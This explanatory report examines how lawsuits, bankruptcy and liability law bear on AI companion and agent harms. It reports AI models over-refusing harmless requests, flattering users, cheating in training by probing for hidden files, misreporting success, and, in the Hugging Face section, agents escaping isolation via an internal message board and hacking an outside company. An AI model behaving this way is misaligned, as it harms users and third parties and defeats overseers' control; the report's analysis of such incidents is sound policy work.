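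If both Character.AI sales close, they will bring in about $44.7 million in cash. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month before it filed. At that rate, it would lose another $21 million to $24 million by 31 December, when it expects to complete the sales. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose secured, administrative and priority creditors take $30 million of the sale money and general unsecured claims total $49 million. The remaining $14.7 million would pay 30 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $1 million claim would receive $300,000. The real payment could be much higher or zero.

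Some injured users may be able to claim against someone other than the bankrupt company. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, that a bankruptcy plan cannot release people or companies that are not themselves bankrupt from claims unless the claimants consent. Families who, unlike Megan Garcia, have not already settled could therefore still pursue Google or Character.AI's founders. A user who never received proper notice of the sale might also be able to sue the new owner. In 2016 a federal appeals court allowed claims against the new General Motors over faulty ignition switches, partly because the old company had known of the defect but had not told the cars' owners before its bankruptcy sale.

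### What a claim is worth on average

On average, a harmed user recovers D × s × w × c, where D is the damages the law allows, s is the chance that someone sues, w is the chance that a case succeeds, and c is the share of the award that the user collects. The damages below come from earlier examples, but all the percentages are guesses.

| Claim | Damages | Sues | Wins | Collects | Average recovery |
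|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's refund if she leaves | €150 | 2% | 80% | 95% | €2 |
| Ben's ticket, no cap | $1,400 | 5% | 30% | 95% | $20 |
| Ben's ticket, capped at 12 months' fees | $240 | 5% | 30% | 95% | $3 |
| Ana's depression | €12,000 | 20% | 40% | 90% | €864 |
| A death, solvent provider | $5 million | 50% | 40% | 95% | $950,000 |
| A death, bankrupt provider | $5 million | 50% | 40% | 30% | $300,000 |

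These averages include people who never sue. For a family that has already sued a solvent provider, the claim is worth 1.9 million dollars on average, before a lawyer's fee of perhaps a third.

Ana's refund claim loses most of its value because hardly anyone sues over 150 euros. A 30% chance that a consumer body would sue for all subscribers would raise the average recovery from 2 euros to 34. A collective action would help the family much less if the provider was bankrupt, because more successful claimants would have to share the same money. That family needs an insurer or a second defendant who can pay.

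## Have lawsuits and enforcement changed how these systems are built?

AI companies have made many safety changes since families began suing over chatbots, some within days of a lawsuit. Legal pressure probably made companies act sooner, especially to limit children's access. The evidence that it changed how AI models behave is weaker, because news reports, proposed laws and the companies' own plans could also explain those changes.

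### What changed, and when

The table lists each product change beside an event that came shortly before it. An access limit restricts who can use a feature, or how much. A warning is a message the user sees. Monitoring means that software, staff or parents watch for signs of danger. Only training changes how the model itself responds.

| Date | Event shortly before | Product change | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
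| February 2023 | Italy orders Replika to stop processing Italians' data | Replika removes erotic role-play | Access limit |
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI adjusts its models to reduce sexual conversations with minors | Training |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers, a crisis-line pop-up and a reminder after an hour | Training, warning |
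| March 2025 | The lawsuits continue | Character.AI gives parents information about teenagers' use | Monitoring |
| April 2025 | Users complain that ChatGPT flatters them | OpenAI withdraws an update to GPT-4o | Training |
| Early August 2025 | None (the Raines sue three weeks later) | ChatGPT starts suggesting breaks | Warning |
| Late August 2025 | Reuters reports on Meta's internal chatbot guidelines | Meta retrains its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers | Training |
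| September 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI; the FTC opens its inquiry into companions | OpenAI introduces parental controls and alerts | Access limit, monitoring |
| October 2025 | The same | OpenAI updates GPT-5 to respond better to distress | Training |
| October 2025 | The FTC inquiry | Meta announces that parents will be able to block AI characters and see what topics teenagers discuss | Access limit, monitoring |
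| November 2025 | Lawsuits, the FTC inquiry and a Senate bill | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Access limit |
| January 2026 | Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI | OpenAI starts predicting users' ages | Access limit |
| January 2026 | New Mexico's trial against Meta approaches | Meta suspends teenagers' access to AI characters | Access limit |
| May 2026 | Florida opens a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in a shooting | ChatGPT starts using safety notes from earlier conversations | Monitoring, training |

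Access limits and training changes have six entries each, but the training changes mostly came earlier. Four of the six training changes came before September 2025, while five of the six access limits came in that month or later. Companies may prefer access limits under legal pressure because a regulator can easily check them. But 14 entries are too few to establish a trend, and companies often change a model's training without announcing it.

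Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for teenagers was the most drastic access limit. It affected about 10% of the app's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In Nolan's *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025), Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families, called the ban a "good first step" but objected that the company had not changed the features that make users, including adults, emotionally dependent. She also asked what would happen to teenagers who suddenly lost a companion they relied on.

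OpenAI's parental controls are milder. According to the company's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off its memory or voice. A teenager's linked account automatically gets less romantic, sexual and violent role-play. If software detects that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team reviews the case and alerts the parents if it finds signs of acute distress. A teenager can unlink the account, but OpenAI then notifies the parent.

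A company can also change a system's replies without retraining a model. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that passes emotional messages to a model better suited to them, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025). The system switches models one message at a time, so a user may talk to two models in one conversation.

By contrast, Google began letting children under 13 use its Gemini chatbot through parent-managed accounts in 2025, while it was a defendant in Garcia's lawsuit.

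To save money, Character.AI also stopped developing its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which chatbots run, and began adapting models that anyone can download, according to Bot Mutiny. Replacing the underlying model can affect a companion's behaviour more than adding a pop-up does.

### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the most detailed figures on a training change. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 with help from more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal replies or rated the model's answers. It then measured how often the model's responses did not fully follow the company's guidelines.

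| Topic | Estimated fall in bad responses in real conversations | Fall in bad responses according to clinicians | Good responses in an automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The results in the clinicians' column are relative to GPT-4o, while those in the other two columns are relative to an earlier version of GPT-5. In the automated test on suicide and self-harm, bad responses fell from 23% to 9%, a reduction of about 61%. OpenAI chose especially difficult conversations for this test, so the model would fail less often in ordinary use.

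Emotional reliance is the most relevant topic for AI companions. OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people when a user seems to be replacing them with the chatbot. The same change would weaken the main attraction of a product sold for companionship.

These figures measure whether ChatGPT follows OpenAI's guidelines, not whether its users are safer. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was acceptable. City AM's *ChatGPT* asks how often such responses prevent harm. To answer that, researchers would need to know what happened to the users afterwards.

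Long conversations are a particular concern because several of the people who died had talked to ChatGPT for months. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that the model's safety training could weaken as a conversation went on. Two months later, the company estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations.

In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), OpenAI reported a further 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. A model that was already 95% reliable could not improve by 50% on the same test, so the new test must have been harder or scored differently. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so the improvement could have been from 60% to 90% or from 10% to 15%.

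The May update also addressed danger that becomes clear only across several conversations. A separate model writes short notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT can use these notes for a limited time. On the default model at the time, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

### What independent tests found

Independent tests in 2025 found that general-purpose chatbots handled crises much better than companion chatbots. In a study published in *JAMA Network Open*, Ryan Brewster and colleagues tested 25 chatbots by posing as teenagers facing suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or a drug problem. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately in 83% of conversations and suggested a source of help in 73%, compared with 22% and 11% for companions.

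Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues applied a stricter standard in a *Scientific Reports* study of 29 chatbot apps. They sent each app messages that showed a steadily rising risk of suicide. No app met the full standard, though about half met a looser one. Apps often failed to give the correct emergency number.

A chatbot can respond well to the most obvious signs of danger and still respond poorly to others. Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research institute RAND wrote 30 questions about suicide, had 13 clinicians rate the risk of each, and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions rated highest risk, but on questions one level lower, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. The researchers asked each question on its own, so they did not test how the chatbots behave after hours of conversation.

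Few outside researchers have compared an old model with its replacement. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent the same 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-4o and GPT-5. It judged 43% of GPT-4o's responses harmful and 53% of GPT-5's. The difference of 11 responses could be due to chance, but it doesn't support OpenAI's report that GPT-5 was better from the start. OpenAI objected that the group had tested the model outside ChatGPT, without the app's other safeguards, and before the October update.

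There is less independent evidence from 2026. In October, a court filing revealed more of the conversations behind Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI, in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves in 2025. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce this behaviour and could not. The result is encouraging, but one reporter's test cannot show how the app responds to millions of users. Repeating the 2025 studies with the same prompts on current versions would be a much better test.

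### Did the law cause the changes?

Replika is the clearest case of a legal order leading to a product change, although Luka did more than the order required. The other cases are less clear because the companies faced several kinds of pressure at once.

The timing of a safety change alone doesn't show whether a lawsuit caused it. Character.AI announced its first limits on sexual conversations with minors on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A company can't design and test such a change in a day, so Character.AI must have started earlier. It may have known a lawsuit was coming or planned the change anyway.

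OpenAI was also planning safeguards before the Raines sued on 26 August 2025. Three weeks earlier, its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) had announced break reminders and work on detecting distress. On the day of the lawsuit, the company described its safeguards in more detail and said that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to publish sooner than planned. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it promised parental controls within a month and said that it had begun building family features earlier in the year. The deaths and the publicity around them most likely sped up work that OpenAI had already started.

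Companies' explanations are only partly helpful. Character.AI attributed its ban to news reports and to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, without mentioning lawsuits. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI said it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". But a defendant has good reason not to credit a lawsuit, because under a 1974 California Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs with a strict liability claim can use a later safety improvement as evidence that the earlier design was defective.

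Legislators may have influenced Character.AI as much as the courts did. Two senators announced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before the company announced that it would ban minors from open-ended chat. California had also just passed SB 243, and the company's ban let it avoid much of the work of complying with that law's rules on minors.

OpenAI consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about its parental controls while both were reviewing its plan to restructure the company. They could have challenged that plan in court, so OpenAI had a strong reason to listen to them, and that reason had little to do with consumer law.

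Competition is a weak explanation for the limits on teenagers. BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* reports that Karandeep Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, said earlier protections had driven away much of the app's under-18 audience and that he expected to lose more. But losing those users may have saved money. Character.AI spent about $10 million a month on computing in 2025, so if minors accounted for a tenth of that, their conversations cost about $1 million a month.

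Press reporting led Meta to retrain its chatbots in August 2025, before any court had ruled on them. Reuters had obtained guidelines that allowed the chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and within weeks Meta removed the examples of such conversations and announced the retraining. The influence of the press is hard to separate from that of the law, though, because journalists rely on chat logs that families publish in their complaints, and attorneys general act on what journalists report.

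Looking at companies that no family had sued can help isolate the effect of lawsuits. Anthropic was one of them in December 2025, when it published results for difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its newest model responded appropriately in 86% of them, compared with 56% for a model it had released in August. The improvement suggests that a company can make progress without being sued, but Anthropic could see what was happening to OpenAI and may have wanted to avoid the same lawsuits.

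Internal documents would be better evidence. If a product plan from early 2025 already contained the October training changes, the lawsuits probably did not cause them. An email showing that OpenAI moved the release forward because of the Raines' complaint would suggest that the lawsuits did have an effect. The Decoder cites a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 as evidence of an earlier push to make ChatGPT more humanlike. The families' lawyers may obtain more documents like it, but those documents may never become public if the cases settle.

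Settlement terms can also show that a lawsuit changed a product. Garcia's settlement is largely secret, so outsiders don't know whether Character.AI had to change anything. When Meta settled a social media case in August 2026, it agreed to sweeping changes to protect children, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*. TechRadar's *Meta settles its alleged social media harm case for $18B* warns that these changes may be almost impossible to enforce. The settlement still shows that plaintiffs can bargain for design changes as well as money.

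### Evidence from older industries

Economists have measured the effects of product liability in other industries, which have faced it for much longer. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending and new products. Low and moderate liability costs were associated with more innovation, and very high costs with less. At the average level, liability raised the ratio of research spending to sales by about 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing methods, which suggests that companies were trying to design safer products.

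The study covers manufacturers in the early 1980s, and it measures innovation, not injuries. AI companies are also hard to place on this curve. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that Character.AI considered its business unsustainable even without its legal problems, so the company may not belong at the harmful end, even though it may appear to.

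*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, examines what happens when suppliers face liability. Around 1990 the American company Vitek went bankrupt after its jaw implants failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases but stopped supplying makers of permanent implants, and other suppliers also withdrew. Patents for implants fell by about 36% compared with patents for other medical devices. In 1998 Congress gave suppliers special protection.

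A developer that rents its model to a small companion provider is in a similar position to DuPont. If the provider goes bankrupt, injured users may sue the developer, which may then decide that companion apps are not worth the risk. Those apps could switch to free models whose developers do less to make them safe. The comparison is limited because DuPont earned almost nothing from implants, while renting out models is a large business for AI developers. A fall in patents also doesn't show whether patients lost good implants or avoided bad ones.

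The third example is a law that reduced liability. U.S. production of small aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and manufacturers blamed lawsuits. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most claims against these manufacturers once an aircraft was 18 years old. Production rose to about 2,800 by 2000, although a strong economy also helped.

In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used the 18-year limit to study safety and found that aircraft became less likely to have an accident once their makers were no longer liable. They attribute this to owners and pilots taking more care when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. The finding is a reason to doubt that more liability always means fewer injuries, but it depends on users who can recognise and control a danger. A 14-year-old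 can't inspect a language model the way a trained pilot can inspect an engine before take-off. The study also followed aircraft that had already been built, so it can't show whether liability leads manufacturers to design safer ones.

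## Do these remedies reward developers for better-aligned AI?

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its users and developers intend and acts in people's real interests. The law rewards alignment if a poorly aligned system costs its developer more than a better one would. That can happen after a death or serious injury, but it is much less common with flattery or an agent's small mistakes, because the people affected rarely sue and may not notice the harm.

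### When safety pays

Economists assume that a firm takes care when it expects to pay for the harm it causes. Judge Learned Hand expressed a similar idea as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore. He reasoned that an owner is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of an accident and L is the resulting loss. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, P is the reduction in probability.

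The Hand formula compares the cost of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) times the size of that harm (L). It counts costs and harms to everyone, but a firm may pay for only some of the harm. If q is the chance that the firm has to pay, the precaution saves it q × P × L on average, so the precaution is profitable only if q is greater than B ÷ (P × L).

The table applies this to two hypothetical safety measures. The developer's actual chances of paying are based on the earlier guesses about how often people sue, win and collect.

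| | Purchase confirmations for an agent | Crisis team for an AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $350,000 | $2 million |
| Harm prevented per year | 1,000 wrong purchases of $1,400, or $1.4 million | One death, valued at $5 million |
| Chance of paying above which the measure is profitable | 25% | 40% |
| Actual chance of paying | 1.4% | 19% |
| Damages the provider avoids | $20,000 | $950,000 |

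Both measures easily pass Hand's test, but neither reduces the provider's damages enough to cover its cost. Providers also avoid legal fees and bad publicity, so the real thresholds are somewhat lower. Tripling the damages, as North Carolina does, would raise the agent provider's saving to only about $60,000.

In theory, a court could correct for this by multiplying damages by 1/q, which is about 5 for the death and 70 for the wrong purchases. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the loss will seldom be constitutional, so a multiplier of 70 is unrealistic. Public enforcement is more promising because one case can cover every customer. If an attorney general had a 30% chance of recovering all 1,000 losses, the developer could expect the confirmations to save at least as much as they cost.

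### Negligence or strict liability?

In 1980, the economist Steven Shavell compared negligence with strict liability, under which even a careful firm pays for the harm it causes. In his model, both rules lead firms to take the same level of care if courts set the negligence standard correctly, but only strict liability also makes firms consider how much of a risky activity to carry out.

Suppose an hour of overnight chat earns a companion provider 10 cents and causes 15 cents of expected harm, even with reasonable safeguards. Under strict liability, the provider would lose 5 cents an hour and would probably limit overnight use. Under negligence, it would keep the 10 cents because it would not owe damages if its safeguards were reasonable.

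Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, sees a similar gap when no known precaution would have prevented an AI model's dangerous behaviour. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that a court can treat the decision to release such a model as careless in itself. He found no case in which a developer had defended itself by saying its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. OpenAI, for example, answered the Raines' suit by saying it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly.

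Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because developers don't capture all the benefits of their models. A freely available model that finds security flaws helps criminals but may help defenders more. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the attacks without crediting it for the defence. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that governments should subsidise such benefits directly instead of letting developers avoid paying for harm. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo thinks American courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers.

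Which firm pays also matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Shavell's later work to argue that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply. For a companion that runs on a rented model, that might be the model's developer for flattery and the companion's provider for overnight use. But making the developer liable does not guarantee a safer model. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), liability gives the developer a direct reason to invest in safety but also reduces the profits that fund it. In one version, the developer raises its fees and safety stays the same.

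### Firms too poor to pay

A firm can't lose more than it owns. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986, and Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that it can arise without a catastrophe. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns below add each programme's cost to the expected loss, first for the developer and then for society.

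| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is best for society. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better here because a careful developer can escape liability. If a court accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would pay $50 million for it and owe nothing after an accident. That is cheaper than the basic programme's $60 million.

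However, under Hand's formula the developer must choose the comprehensive programme, because spending the extra $150 million prevents $800 million of expected harm. If courts insisted on that programme, the developer would save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. In this example, negligence liability improves safety only if courts demand less care than Hand's formula requires.

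### Flattery that users like

Ordinary training can make a model sycophantic. People rate a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score well. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. A company can end up with the same result if it chooses between versions by how often users return.

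This happened with OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it later said had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought its tone was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising absurd or dangerous plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

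A 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues helps explain why user ratings are a poor guide. They found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated these answers higher and were more willing to use the model again.

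Those results suggest that flattery can be profitable. If it helps a provider with 10 million subscribers at $20 a month keep 1% more of them for a year, it is worth $24 million. If the provider thinks it has a 10% chance of being penalised, the penalty has to exceed $240 million to cancel that gain. The New Mexico jury's $375 million penalty against Meta shows that a state can win that much, at least at trial.

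Refunds would do little, because satisfied users don't ask for their money back. Product liability can be expensive, but it covers only serious injuries, so it gives OpenAI a strong reason to stop ChatGPT from encouraging a delusion and hardly any reason to stop it from praising a bad business plan. A state deception case fits ordinary flattery better, because a court can penalize each violation without calculating each user's loss. If a company advertised honest advice but chose a more flattering version to keep subscribers, its own test results would be useful evidence. A company that promised nothing about honesty would be much harder to sue.

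### Agents that go too far or misreport their work

Training can also teach an agent to finish a task even when doing so harms the user. If an automated check rewards a booking agent for every completed trip, the agent scores better by buying a doubtful ticket than by stopping to ask. Training can similarly lead to false reports if a grader rewards claims of success without checking them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of the company's internal models tried to cheat increasingly often during training, by searching for hidden files or probing the system. The training rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI also found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they worked longer.

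A user like Ben could rely on *Moffatt v. Air Canada* to sue over a false report. It is harder to sue over an agent that exceeds its instructions, because the instructions may be vague and negligence law seldom covers purely financial losses.

Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to American negligence law that would help some users. Courts would allow claims for financial or emotional harm if a model behaved much like a person committing a serious wrong, such as theft. They would also let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, without further evidence about how the company built the model. An agent that spent Ben's money after he had told it to stop might qualify, but one that misunderstood "get me to Denver" probably wouldn't.

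Liability might also lead providers to add approval buttons instead of training better agents. An approval step helps if it shows the price and asks a clear question, but a user who sees 40 requests a day will start clicking without reading. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the person who approves the final step can face liability while the designer of the part that caused the error does not. If courts treat every click as informed consent, a provider can reduce its liability without improving the agent.

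### The case for stronger liability

Weil wants courts to use cases about small failures to make developers pay for the risk of large ones. In his example, an AI system recruits people for a drug trial through deception and coercion, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages would come to $10 million. If a jury also found that using the system had created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion, so each of the 100 would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

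This approach avoids the judgment-proof problem, because the developer pays after a near miss, while it still has money. It would also reward alignment directly. A company would owe more for an agent that hid a small theft than for one that made an honest mistake of the same size, since hiding a theft suggests the agent could do something much worse.

Weil acknowledges two obstacles to his plan in American law. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award many times the actual loss, while his example uses a ratio of 200 to 1. A legislature could change the first rule, but the limit on the ratio comes partly from the Constitution. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that regulators must make similar estimates with less information, because they act before anything has gone wrong.

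He would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with higher limits for more dangerous models. Developers would then pay for some of the risk in advance through their premiums, and a developer that could neither get insurance nor set aside enough money could not release its model.

Lawsuits can also improve safety by revealing what a company knew. Negligence claims are especially good for this because the plaintiff has to investigate what the company did. Several complaints against OpenAI allege that it squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to launch the model a day before Google's Gemini. OpenAI maintains that its testing was thorough. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the reputational harm from a lawsuit can deter companies more than the money they lose.

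### Reasons for doubt

In a 2010 article, A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell questioned whether product liability is worth its cost for widely sold products. They argued that regulators and the fear of losing customers already encourage safety. They also estimated that getting one dollar to an injured person costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. The few statistical studies they found did not show that liability had made products safer.

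John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied that so little evidence could not support such a broad conclusion. They also objected to judging the law only by its effect on accidents and costs, because product liability gives injured people a way to hold a wrongdoer responsible.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument fits some AI failures better than others. Customers notice when an agent buys the wrong ticket, and they can switch to another agent. Users also forced OpenAI to withdraw its flattering update within three days, much faster than a court could have acted. But that update's flattery was unusually crude, and customers won't punish a subtler form that they enjoy. AI companions also face far less regulation than aircraft or medicines.

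A developer might also respond to liability by making its models refuse too much, because it can owe millions for a harmful answer but almost never pays for withholding a useful one. Malpractice liability gives doctors a similar incentive to order unnecessary tests. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan (1996) studied elderly heart patients and found that limits on this liability cut hospital spending by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. In a 2023 test of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% outright.

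Over-refusal is partly a technical problem, and developers have made progress on it. In 2025 OpenAI began training GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that was still safe, instead of simply complying or refusing. Courts could encourage this approach by asking whether an answer was reasonable as a whole. A rule that penalised any discussion of suicide would discourage it, and could lead developers to offer distressed users only a helpline number.

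Another risk is that providers will make cosmetic fixes, because pop-ups and age checks are easier to show a jury than an improvement in a model's judgement. Weil's plan could encourage a more dangerous version of this problem. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, one contributor worries that companies would eliminate the small failures that lead to punitive damages without doing much about the risk of catastrophe. A developer might, for example, train a model that never deceives people in ordinary purchases but would still deceive them when more is at stake.

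The most serious objection is that liability can discourage companies from looking for harm. A test that finds a danger also creates evidence that the company knew about it, and that evidence can lead to punitive damages. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent helps both researchers and the families suing the company. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that fear of liability has already led companies to suppress the findings of investigations into cyberattacks.

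Strict liability would only partly solve this problem, because evidence that a developer knew about a risk would still increase punitive damages. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments or independent experts need the power to check how developers investigate risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also recommends anonymous reporting to a government database, so that companies can more safely share what they learn.

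### The break-in at Hugging Face

Consumer remedies mostly protect customers who buy or use a product. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, running on an unreleased model, harmed a company that was not acting as a customer.

The company was running cybersecurity tests with weaker safeguards than those on its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open internet access, but they turned an internal software storage service into a message board and used it to share ways of getting online. Many were stuck on difficult tasks, so they looked for solutions elsewhere. Between 10 and 13 July, they used login credentials exposed online, together with previously unknown security flaws, to break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* puts the number of agents at 700.

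OpenAI's security system raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company disclosed its involvement two days later. An internal team had already seen message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled an earlier security incident in July did not know how significant this was. That could help someone prove negligence. It also supports the objection in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) that the word "rogue" draws attention away from management's decisions.

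OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. Nobody had bought the model, so there was nothing to refund and no misleading advertisement for it. Product liability generally applies only to a product that someone has supplied. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for a full public record of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The advocacy group LASST did sue, asking a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI calls the suit "without merit", according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026).

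Criminal law also has a gap here, because the main US hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts by itself. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports Weil's warning that existing law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. Similar problems can arise with products that people already use. In Australia, a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The person removed had no contract with the agent's provider.

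Stanciuc also reports that Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would penalise developers that do not reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack. A stricter draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make even careful developers liable for harm their models cause.

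None of these proposals would enable a bankrupt company to pay for a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict liability up to a limit for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. A limit makes the risk easier to insure, but Weil opposes one because developers would not bear the cost of the worst outcomes. Altman's framework also concerns cyberattacks, so it would give developers no new reason to build companions that flatter users less.
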